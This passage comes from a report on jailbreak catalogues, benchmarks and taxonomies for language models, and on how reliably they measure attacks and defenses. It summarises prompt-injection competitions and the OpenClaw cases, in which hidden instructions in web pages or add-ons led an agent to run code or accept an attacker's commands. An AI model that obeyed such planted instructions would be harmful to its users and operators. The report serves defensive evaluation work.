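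Scores are also hard to compare between studies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) examined six widely used programs that judge whether a jailbreak has worked and found that they define success differently. A defense could seem to improve because its developers switched to a stricter definition of a successful attack. At a minimum, a catalogue score should come with the name of the evaluator, separate results for each class of attack, and the share of harmless requests refused.

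### Faster responses to known attacks

A catalogue of known attacks can be useful even if it doesn't anticipate new ones. Many attackers copy prompts they find online, so a provider that has seen an attack once can try to stop it when others reuse it. The experiments support this claim quite well. When Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent with empty stores and let it learn only from its own mistakes, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

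Sangfor's experience suggests that this can work in practice too. Staff used to label examples and retrain the filter by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. The automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write Sangfor's examples are weak in such languages.

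Most of the time saved came from automation rather than from classifying attacks, but the process does rely on something like a catalogue entry. For a new disguise, staff write a description of the technique and attach at least 30 examples, and the system uses both to generate about 4,000 training examples. It also keeps the instructions it used to check those examples, in case the same technique returns. Nobody has measured how much slower the process would be with the examples alone. An experiment could give the system the same examples with and without the descriptions, then compare how long the filter takes to reach the same score.

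The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices the attack. GuardrailAgent has a similar limitation, because it adds a missed prompt to its store only if the later check on the model's answer catches it. In a test on jailbreaks that were known to work, that check caught only 16% of the prompts that had got past the first check, so most of the missed prompts would not have been added to the store. Sangfor's process also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it isn't designed for gradual attacks like those in many of the Italian dialogues.

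Peng and colleagues point out that the value of a fast response depends on how much harm each success can do. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak ten times an hour, and it always works until the provider blocks it. Blocking it after 16 hours instead of 90 would prevent 740 of 900 successes. If each success produced an insulting joke or a crude scam email, the faster response would prevent most of the harm. But if the first success gave someone the missing step for a biological weapon, preventing later successes would not undo that.

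## Benchmark audits and attack records for language models

Many developers who test models against known attacks use public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts or scenarios with a standard scoring method. These developers depend on whoever chose the attacks in the benchmark. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) compared six of these benchmarks with the attacks described in 932 research papers and concluded that the benchmarks leave at least three-quarters of the possible combinations of target and method untested.

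All four researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that could benefit if customers decided free benchmarks were inadequate. But they published their data and code, so others can check the result.

### How the audit sorted the attacks

The papers date from 2023 to early 2026 and came from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database. The audit had four main steps:

1. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed the attacks it mentioned, leaving out those that tamper with training. This produced 6,366 mentions.
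2. The researchers merged different names for the same attack, using software and more than 50 hand-made groups of names. This left 2,521 attacks.
3. They drew up a taxonomy with 507 end points, or leaves, each for one type of attack. Gemini then assigned about 95% of the attacks to leaves, and simple name matching dealt with the rest.
4. They placed each leaf in a grid according to the attacker's target and technique.

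The 932 papers contain at least one attack for 401 of the taxonomy's 507 leaves. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker might try, such as hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation. About a fifth of the taxonomy therefore lists possible attacks to look out for, without an example from the papers.

The merging made a large difference because researchers name attacks inconsistently. GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply, had 29 names across 376 papers. Without merging, it could have been counted as 29 attacks. But the taxonomy also groups some different attacks together. Sixty leaves contain ten or more techniques each, and one leaf, for altered images, contains 126.

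Iyer and colleagues also measured how often two experts agreed on the labels for 115 attacks. The experts reviewed the attacks separately and chose the same leaf for 70% of them and the same cell of the grid for 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for leaves and 0.84 for cells, which is good agreement for so many categories. However, Gemini had already assigned the labels, and one expert accepted them much more readily than the other, so the experts might have agreed less if they had started from scratch.

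### Six cells out of 24

The grid's rows show what the attacker wants, and its columns show which defense the attack gets around. Disguised wording, for example, gets around filters on the user's input. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell and has a check mark in a cell if at least one benchmark tests it.

| Attacker's aim | Conflicting instructions | Persuasion | Disguised wording | Images or sound | Instructions in outside material | Model's internal workings |
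|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 ✓ | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 ✓ | 0 | 13 |
| Control of the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, a collection of 18 attack methods and 510 harmful tasks, covers the four checked cells in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which use hidden instructions to test agents, each cover the other two checked cells. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional cells. Together the six benchmarks cover 25% of the grid, or 17% without the partly covered cells.

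Of the three main benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, while HarmBench shares none with either. Iyer and colleagues write that the three have no cells in common, which is true only of HarmBench.

A cell without leaves doesn't necessarily mean that nobody has tried the attack. The researchers describe one of those cells as a gap in the papers they collected, yet InjecAgent has 544 test cases for stealing data through hidden instructions. These attacks probably fall under control of the system's tools in the taxonomy, because each leaf can go in only one cell.

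The 25% figure also depends on counting cells rather than leaves. The six tested cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, or about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a subject with few leaves may be neglected rather than safe. That is reasonable, but counting cells has the same fault as technique coverage, because a cell with one leaf counts as much as a cell with 125. Neither percentage measures how often attackers use a method or how much damage it does.

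The bottom row shows the most convincing gap. One published attack made models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning while still giving correct answers. All six benchmarks score what the model writes, so they would record this as normal behavior, even though the operator would pay for the extra computing. Testing for it would require measuring cost and delay.

The last column matters less to some defenders because several of its attacks require access to the model's internal workings, which an ordinary customer of a hosted chatbot doesn't have. Some of the other gaps may exist only because the audit covered six benchmarks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several other benchmarks for agents. One of them, AgentHarm, tests whether agents carry out harmful requests made directly by the user, and would probably fill a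 cell in the second row.

### MLCommons' change of approach

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops benchmarks, has moved from a collection of jailbreak prompts to a taxonomy. For its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, it tested models first with 1,200 plain prompts in twelve risk categories, then with prompts that used known jailbreak techniques. Of the 39 unnamed systems with reported results, 35 received a lower grade on the jailbreak prompts than on the plain ones, six of them by two grades, and none received a higher grade.

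These grades show that jailbreaks weakened most of the systems, but not which kinds of jailbreak were responsible. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that version 0.5 mostly used informal labels for its attacks. Well-known styles such as role play tend to dominate informal collections. If the collection changes between editions, a model's score can improve even though the model is no harder to attack.

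Version 0.7, published in February 2026, therefore classifies attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model. It has four main branches:

| Branch | How the prompt works |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning |
| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in a code or unusual format |
| Overt carriers | Openly tries to override the rules, for example through role play |
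| Composition and ordering | Splits up, mixes or rearranges parts of the request |

Maple and colleagues searched academic databases and public collections for attacks that first appeared between 2015 and 2025. They included an attack only if it worked in a single message and the source described it in enough detail to classify it. They excluded instructions hidden in outside material, flaws in the surrounding software, and attacks that need a longer conversation or a change of language.

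They also made an exception for attacks that suddenly become prominent. MLCommons' security group can add such an attack if the group agrees it has had substantial press coverage, spread quickly among practitioners or attracted interest from standards bodies. This lets the taxonomy be updated faster than academic papers are published. But press coverage probably goes to the same famous styles that Maple and colleagues wanted to keep from dominating the tests. They limit this risk by recording such attacks separately.

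New kinds of attack should get new leaves without changing the meaning of old categories, a rule that would have spared ATT&CK's users much of the relabeling after MITRE split Defense Evasion. Every prompt must also fit exactly one leaf, which makes results easier to count but excludes prompts that combine several methods with no clear main one. In the Rome challenge, dialogues that used any technique used an average of nearly two of Giarrusso and colleagues' attack families. A benchmark of single methods could miss attacks that work only in combination.

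Version 0.7 has no model scores, and MLCommons (2026) said in announcing it, "This is not a Benchmark release". Maple and colleagues withheld results because they hadn't measured how reliable the automated judges were on each kind of attack. A judge might recognize a harmful answer in plain English but miss the same answer in code, and its average accuracy could still look good if most answers were in plain English. The same doubt about the judges' reliability probably applies to the grades in version 0.5.

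MLCommons has promised that version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark will have public results that name the systems tested. It doesn't appear to have released that version by early December 2026. In June, it was still listing version 0.5, which it calls a draft.

### Public competitions

Competitions show what people try when nobody gives them a fixed list of prompts. Dziemian and colleagues describe one that the AI testing company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Participants tried to make AI agents do something harmful by hiding instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. The competition had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved using software tools, 15 involved coding and eight involved operating a computer screen.

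The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. The judges never saw the other attempts, so the 3.2% figure may leave out some successes that participants didn't recognize or bother to submit.

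The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families.

Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly what action the agent had to take, which made attacks easier. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single attack. However, most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to conceal what had happened. In those scenarios, an agent that sent out private data and then admitted it would count as having resisted the attack, even though the data had leaked.

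An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), tested 22 models against both direct attacks and hidden instructions from March 8 to April 6, 2025. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had time to learn from attacking the other models. This may have raised the measured success rate of attacks against it. A ranking of models can therefore depend partly on when each one entered.

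Competitions also supply attacks for later benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 public competitions and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them. In November 2026 it reported that jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures help compare models, but outsiders can't check which types of attack the test includes.

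Researchers can also compare models by estimating the cost of a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in July 2026 the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Unlike a single-attempt success rate, this measure accounts for repeated attempts.

### The OpenClaw cases in ATLAS

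ATLAS includes case studies as well as techniques. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. MITRE published the results on February 9, six days after the date of the latest case.

| Date in 2026 | What researchers found or demonstrated |
|---|---|
| January 25 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet. An outsider could read stored login details and give the agent commands. |
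| January 26 | An add-on from a public registry could contain hidden instructions that ran code on the user's computer. |
| February 1 | A single click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the agent's settings and take over the computer. |
| February 3 | Hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent run a program and keep accepting commands from the attacker. |

The third case involves a flaw in particular versions of the software, so it has a CVE number (CVE-2026-25253). The others mostly exploit things the agent is meant to do, such as reading web pages and using add-ons, so updating the software may not be enough to stop them.

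MITRE identified seven new techniques during the investigation. In its table, it lists the mitigation for three techniques as "Still Under Investigation". Similar notes would also help readers of ATT&CK.

The case studies are weaker evidence of what criminals do, because researchers found or demonstrated all four problems and MITRE's report doesn't describe a criminal using any of them. According to the report, the malicious add-on was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws in the registry's interface to create false trust, so the number may not reflect 4,000 people who chose to install it.

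MITRE nevertheless suggests using a technique's maturity as a rough guide to its likelihood in the real world. Sundar (2026) goes further in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, referring to techniques that adversaries "rely on". Four demonstrations show that an attack is possible, which is a good reason to test for it. They can't establish that adversaries rely on it, especially since researchers tend to choose attacks that are new or dramatic.

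### What the tests include

The benchmarks, competitions and case studies cover quite different attacks.

| Kind of attack | The six audited benchmarks | MLCommons 0.7 | Example from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in one message | Included | Included | Prompts that people share online |
| Jailbreak over several messages | Not in HarmBench | Excluded | The Rome challenge, with about three attack prompts per dialogue |
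| Instructions hidden in outside material | Included | Excluded | Gray Swan's competition and two OpenClaw cases |
| Flaws or unsafe settings in the surrounding software | Not included | Excluded | Two OpenClaw cases |

MLCommons' taxonomy would leave out all four OpenClaw cases. That is reasonable for a jailbreak benchmark, but a company that uses an agent would need other tests too, because a good jailbreak score wouldn't show whether the agent's control page was open to the internet.

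Cisco (2026) argues that widely used benchmarks understate the danger from attackers who keep trying, because tests such as HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate test only single messages. Cisco sells AI security products, but the Rome challenge and Gray Swan's competition support its point that people try repeatedly.

The mix of methods also differs. Iyer and colleagues count ten of HarmBench's 18 methods that use automated searches to produce odd strings or disguised prompts. In the Rome challenge, about half of the dialogues used a role or fictional setting, and only a tenth used encoding or obfuscation. The students had two hours and a weakly protected model, so they had little reason to try anything complicated, and a well-funded attacker might choose differently. Still, HarmBench's average across methods would be a poor estimate of how a model would do against people like these students.

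Newer tests don't necessarily cover more kinds of attack. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common attack techniques. It also checks whether models answer harmless questions. But because the index measures refusals, it wouldn't show whether an agent follows instructions hidden in an email.

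### Why observed attacks are a biased sample

Prizes influence which attacks people submit. In the competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the organizers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. This encourages people to remove everything an attack doesn't need, which is useful for research. But a real attacker who can fill a whole web page has no reason to be brief, so a catalogue based on the winning entries could make attacks look shorter than they usually are.

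A few people can also dominate the results. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants contributed disproportionately, so the most common strategy may have been the favorite of one very active participant. Gray Swan reduced another bias by hiding the models' names and varying their order, which kept participants from all concentrating on the most famous model.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have a different bias because a program normally pays only for the first report of a problem. People who find the same jailbreak later have little reason to report it, so bounty records can reveal new methods but are a poor guide to how common each method is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a shared severity scale. Such a scale would make reports easier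 to compare, but the number of reports still wouldn't measure the number of attacks.

AI developers see far more attacks than anyone else, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic's study of banned accounts, for example, focused on what the users wanted to do to other people's networks, so it contains little about their jailbreak methods.

Gray Swan did not publish most of the attacks found in its public competition. It gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on models with downloadable weights, and gave the government institutes the full data. The public received only 95 attacks on the Chinese model Qwen, none of which worked on any of the closed models in the competition. Withholding the rest avoids giving criminals working attacks on widely used products, but it also means that anyone who builds a filter from the public set will be training it on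 attacks that the closed models resisted.

Incident records undercount attacks that nobody notices, which can distort comparisons between methods. Suppose two methods each succeed 100 times, and users notice half of the successes with the first but only 2% with the second. The records would contain 50 cases of the first method and two of the second, so the first would appear to account for 96% of successful attacks instead of half. Dziemian and colleagues' results show that this is a realistic concern, because thousands of the successful attacks left no obvious sign in the agent's final answer.

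A developer could estimate how many attacks it misses by secretly adding test attacks to the traffic its monitoring system checks. If the system detected 20 of 100 successful test attacks and 40 real ones over the same period, the total number of real attacks would probably be about 200. The estimate would be reliable only if the test attacks were about as hard to detect as the real ones, so the testers would need to include methods the monitoring system wasn't built to recognize.

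## What the cybersecurity record predicts for jailbreak taxonomies

People who maintain lists of jailbreaks can learn from ATT&CK and CAPEC only where jailbreaks resemble other attacks on computer systems. Many of the practical problems are the same. But language models are less predictable than ordinary software, and their providers can sometimes fix them much faster.

### How far the analogy holds

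Expertise is scarce in both fields. Most companies that build a language model into a product probably employ nobody who has attacked one, so their developers need a catalogue to learn about jailbreaks, just as a programmer might use CAPEC to learn about SQL injection.

Both fields also need common names. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, with two coders independently listing the attacks they found. One listed 280 and the other 251, but only 164 entries appeared on both lists. The coders had the same sources, so they must have missed different attacks or divided the same ones differently. Two security companies that each advertise tests of 250 attacks may therefore be offering tests with little in common.

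Flattering scores are also a problem in both fields. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new method could pick the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. CrowdStrike's 100% detection claim in 2020 also depended on what the company counted as a success.

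A detection rule in network defense normally gives the same result each time it is applied to the same log entry, but a language model's output can vary even when the prompt is the same. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 prompts with random word choice switched off, and 6.3% of the responses still changed. When the program that judged the attacks evaluated the same response twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. A taxonomy therefore needs to record an attack's success rate over repeated trials, not just whether a model resisted it.

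Providers can also change a hosted model or its filters without telling customers, so a test result may describe a system that no longer exists. Hong and colleagues treat their scores for hosted models as measurements on a particular date.

Central control also helps defenders. When MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK, each company has to obtain and enable a detection rule. A model provider can retrain one filter and protect all its customers at once, and Sangfor's process for this takes about a day. A jailbreak taxonomy could therefore help a lot even if only a few large providers used it. But people who have downloaded a model can keep running the old version without any filter.

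New variants of a jailbreak take little effort to produce. Bianco argued that intruders suffer when they have to learn new behavior, but someone attacking a language model can ask another model to write the next attempt. When Hong and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the prompts for one attack, the attack's success rate against the small model Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61%.

Attackers may not even need a new prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an older model, after setting its word choice to be unusually random. For 83% of the requests, a judge marked at least one answer as a success. The requests came from Chu and colleagues' collection, which includes some fairly innocent ones, so the figure overstates the danger. It still shows that repeating a plain request can rival a sophisticated method.

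The cybersecurity record should be a good guide to problems with a jailbreak taxonomy's editions, labels and links to defenses, because these mostly depend on how people maintain and use a list. It is a poorer guide to how much protection the taxonomy will provide. New variants of a jailbreak are easy to produce, which should make a list less protective, but providers can update their models centrally, which should offset some of that loss. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is larger.

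### Four predictions

| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| New editions of a taxonomy will change models' scores even when the models and attacks stay the same. | High | When testers score the same saved results under successive editions, the scores differ no more than they do between repeated runs of one test. |
| Finer classes will help developers make repairs but lower agreement between labelers. | High for agreement, moderate for repairs | Equally trained labelers agree as well on fine classes as on coarse ones, after allowing for chance. Or developers who get fine labels stop no more new variants than those who get coarse ones. |
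| Readers will take a bare link between an attack and a defense as evidence of protection. | Moderate | In a randomized trial, readers who see only the link expect no more protection than readers who also see weak test results. |
| If buyers reward coverage, coverage scores will rise without matching gains against attacks that vendors haven't seen. | Moderate | Across several products, higher coverage regularly comes with much better results on private and adaptive tests. |

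### Comparing scores across editions

The evidence for the prediction about editions is mostly arithmetic. When a catalogue grows, the same rules cover a smaller share of it, as the Carbon Black figures showed. Scores can also change when an identifier changes meaning, as TA0005 did when MITRE split Defense Evasion. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so its users could face these problems more often.

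In a hypothetical example, a provider tests its model in March and September with the same 200 attacks, half role play and half disguised wording. Its score is the average success rate across classes, so lower is better. Between the tests, the taxonomy's editors split role play into two equal classes, and the attacks in each new class succeed 10% of the time.

| Test | Model version | Filter version | Role play | Disguised wording | Score under edition 1 (two classes) | Score under edition 2 (three classes) |
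|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.0 | A | 10 of 100 succeed | 40 of 100 succeed | 25% | 20% |
| September | 1.1 | B | 10 of 100 succeed | 34 of 100 succeed | 22% | 18% |

If the provider publishes each score under the edition current at the time, readers will see a fall from 25% to 18%. Most of that fall comes from the split, which gave more weight to role play, an attack the model already handled well. The score fell by three points under edition 1 alone and by two under edition 2 alone.

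The table also doesn't show whether the improvement came from the new model or the new filter. Testing model 1.1 with filter A would help separate their effects. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, since answers vary between runs.

Relabeling old results is fairly easy if the provider has saved the prompts and answers. But if edition 2 adds a class of attack that nobody tried in March, someone has to run those attacks on model 1.0, which the provider may have withdrawn. One solution is to keep a fixed set of attacks in every test, report its results separately and add new attacks alongside it. The fixed set will become less useful as developers train against it, but it can show how much of a change in the score comes from the new edition.

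The program that judges the answers also needs a version number. Hong and colleagues ran one widely used judge twice on the same saved answers. When they included the full attack prompt, it marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on which model had written the prompts. When they included the original harmful question instead, the range was 3% to 18%.

Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for the success rate that a tester should expect to measure:

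measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A judge that recognized 90% of the real successes and counted 30% of the failures as successes would produce the 60% rate.

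If taxonomy editors published machine-readable lists of changes, as MITRE does, a program could flag the scores that need recalculating and ignore patches such as typo fixes.

### Finer classes and agreement between labelers

A developer often needs a specific label to know what to repair. One filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, which looks for improbable text, blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a string of odd characters and none of 100 that used fluent sentences. If a taxonomy had put both kinds in a single class called "jailbreak", the filter would have appeared to stop half of all jailbreaks, and the developer wouldn't have known that it missed the fluent ones.

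But labelers are more likely to disagree when they have more classes to choose from. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows by how much:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two labelers sort the same jailbreaks into four coarse classes and then into 20 fine ones. If the classes at each level are equally common, the labelers would agree by chance on 25% of the coarse labels and 5% of the fine ones.

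| Invented example | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coarse classes | 0.85 | 0.25 | (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80 |
| Twenty fine classes | 0.55 | 0.05 | (0.55 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 |

Kappa adjusts for the harder task of using fine classes, but it is still much lower with them than with coarse ones. The labelers disagree on 15 of the jailbreaks when they use coarse classes and on 45 when they use fine ones. If one fine class appeared to grow by a fifth, the increase might therefore reflect only a change of labelers.

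The best evidence comes from studies in which people labeled the same material at two levels of detail and agreed more on the broader categories. In *SalamahBench* (2026), annotators judged the safety of 1,440 answers from Arabic language models, and kappa was 0.71 with two classes and 0.60 with three. Iyer and colleagues' experts likewise agreed more on the cells of their grid than on its finer leaves. Outside security, merging categories raised kappa for every set of reviews in *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025), although agreement on one set remained poor.

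Even careful researchers can struggle to apply fine-grained ATT&CK labels consistently. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) labeled sentences from 83 incident reports. After they reviewed 981 sentences with low agreement, their average kappa was still only 0.68. Of the 114 techniques they found, 49 fell short of their target of 0.7, even though they had left out sub-techniques.

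Clear instructions can make up for some of this. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports agreement of 0.76 (kappa) on ATT&CK techniques among annotators who followed a written protocol. In *AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues, 2024), where the second expert had little time for training, the two experts' lists of techniques matched with an F1 score of only 54 out of 100. The two studies used different texts and measures, so training may not explain the whole gap.

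Editors can also improve the classes themselves. *SoK: A Taxonomy for Cybersecurity Incident Response Influence Factors* (2026) describes a taxonomy whose inter-rater agreement (kappa) rose from 0.39 to 0.53 after its developers rewrote the names and descriptions. They still had to merge some classes.

How well people can apply a taxonomy depends on what its labels describe as well as how many there are. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe runs of AI agents. On average, they matched the benchmark's official labels 85% of the time for where the risk came from and what harm it could do, but only 67% for how the agent had failed. A taxonomy based on weaknesses in the model, like Peláez-González and colleagues' scheme, may be similarly hard to apply.

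A sensible compromise is a taxonomy with two levels, a coarse one for public statistics and a fine one for repairs. Editors should split a class only when its two halves need different fixes. They should also publish kappa for each class, because a good average can hide many classes that labelers can't apply reliably.

The claim about repairs is less certain than the claim about agreement. The text filter shows that a coarse class can hide an important difference, but it doesn't show that developers with finer labels build better defenses. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of developers the same failed attacks, one group with coarse labels and the other with fine labels, and then attacking the repaired systems with new variants.

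### What a mitigation entry should record

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 links between attacks on AI agents and defenses that a source had proposed or tested against them. For 382 (58%), they found no test of the defense against that attack. They rated the test results for the other 278.

| Evidence for the link | Links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: the attack rarely succeeded in the test | 32 | 5% |
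| Partial: the defense helped but left important gaps | 107 | 16% |
| Limited: protection was weak or depended heavily on assumptions | 139 | 21% |
| Not tested | 382 | 58% |

These figures may be somewhat pessimistic because many of the tests probably come from papers that introduce an attack, and their authors have a reason to choose defenses that the attack can beat. The coders also agreed much less about where in the system a defense acts (kappa 0.37) than about the class of attack (kappa 0.75). Even so, counting each link as protection would often be wrong.

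Readers may well make that mistake, since the risk company told Virkud and colleagues that some of its customers read ATT&CK coverage that way. The prediction about links deserves only moderate confidence because this evidence is a comment about a few customers, not an experiment.

A taxonomy entry based on a test would be much more useful than one that only links an attack to a defense, such as "Role play: use an input filter".

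| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Role play in a single message |
| Defense | Input filter, version 2.3 |
| Model and test date | Model 4.1, October 12, 2026 |
| Measured effect on recorded attacks | Successes fell from 80 to 8 of 200 harmful requests, with one attempt each |
| Adaptive result | Successes fell from 180 to 124 of 200 requests, with up to 50 attempts each |
| Harmless role-play requests refused | Rose from 2% to 5% of 1,000 |
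| Judge | Judge version 1.4, which agreed with human reviewers on 92 of 100 answers |
| Not tested | Longer conversations and instructions hidden in documents |

This filter stops 90% of the recorded attacks that used to work but less than a third of the adaptive ones. It would be worth having against people who copy prompts from a website, but not as the only defense against a determined attacker. A service with 100,000 harmless role-play requests a day would also refuse about 3,000 more of them. Whenever the provider changes the model or the filter, it should mark the entry as out of date until someone repeats the test.

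Two real defenses show why each field matters, since a bare link would make both look like sensible precautions. Hong and colleagues tested a simple output filter on six hosted models. It reduced the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by about 61 percentage points. Another defense, which adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, made harmful answers slightly more common according to the main judge and had no clear effect according to a second.

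Results against adaptive attackers should be reported with the attack method, because success rates can depend on it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard model (a separate language model that screens prompts and answers) cut attack success from 74% to 3% when the attacker searched for effective combinations of stock sentences. When another language model rewrote the prompts instead, 19% of attacks succeeded, even with only a thirtieth of the search budget.

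### Two defenses that fail on the same attacks

A catalogue may list several defenses for one attack, and readers may assume that using all of them multiplies the protection. Whether it does depends on how far their failures overlap. If two filters examine the same prompt, the chance that both let it through is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each filter misses 10 of 100 attacks. If their failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), about one attack gets past both. If ρ is 0.5, between five and six get past both. If the filters miss exactly the same attacks (ρ = 1), all ten get through, so the second filter stops no additional attacks.

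Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much layering defenses helps, using seven defenses on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safeguards. They tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger defense alone. The six defenses other than the guard model together reduced attack success to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The expected rate, calculated by combining the results of the separate tests, was 47%.

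With the guard model included, the full set of seven defenses let through 2% of attacks, and the guard model alone let through 3%, a difference too small to be meaningful. But the full set refused far more harmless prompts, 83 of 100 compared with 26 for the guard model alone. The full set refused 23 harmless prompts that no defense had refused on its own, because some defenses changed the prompt or instructions that later ones worked with.

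These tests probably understate what good layers can do, because several of the defenses almost never blocked anything. The researchers also found that much of the overlap came from the requests themselves, some of which were easily answered whichever defense was in place. But the results are a good reason for a mitigation entry to name the other defenses in use during the test. A provider that wants to claim the benefit of several layers should attack them together.

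### Buyers, auditors and regulators

Organizations already use cybersecurity catalogues to judge one another. Virkud and colleagues reported that consultants regularly audit their clients' coverage of ATT&CK, and expected that insurers might soon consider coverage when setting premiums. Western Australia's government expects service providers to report their coverage. Buyers of AI systems will probably want similar scores.

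If vendors are rewarded for coverage alone, they will have the same incentives as the security companies that made their products raise alerts on every kind of noise in MITRE's tests. Low agreement between labelers makes it easier to inflate coverage, because a vendor can assign a test to whichever class isn't covered yet.

In a hypothetical example, two vendors use a taxonomy with 20 classes. Vendor A has tried one prompt from each class and blocks all 20, so it advertises 100% coverage. Vendor B has worked on only 12 classes, or 60%, but has tried many variants of each. A buyer then tests both with new variants.

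| Vendor | Advertised coverage | New attacks that succeed in covered classes | New attacks that succeed in other classes | Average over all 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | (none) | 40% |
| B | 60% | 8% | 45% | 23% |

Vendor B is the better choice for most buyers, despite its lower coverage. The taxonomy is still useful because it shows where Vendor B is weak. A buyer whose product needs protection against one of the eight neglected classes should ask Vendor B to do more work on that class or choose another vendor.

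Buyers can first choose the attack classes that matter for their product. For example, a company whose agent reads customers' emails should care more about hidden instructions than about role play. Buyers can then ask the vendor for a full mitigation entry for each of those classes and send it a sample of their own harmless requests to see how many the product refuses. The contract could require the vendor to report changes to the model or filters and to repeat the most important tests after each change.

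Auditors can check whether the entries are true. They could rerun a random sample, have a second person label some of the attacks, and add new variants that the vendor hasn't seen. They also need enough attempts to detect a low success rate. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, an auditor who makes 60 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing none succeed. If the rate is 1%, that chance is about 55%. Sixty blocked attacks are therefore reasonable evidence that the success rate is below 5%, but poor evidence that it is below 1%.

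Regulators can more safely use a taxonomy to classify reported incidents than to set a pass mark. If every company reports incidents using the same coarse classes, a regulator can see when several have the same problem. Requiring a coverage score would encourage the kind of testing that let medical record systems pass certification with serious flaws.

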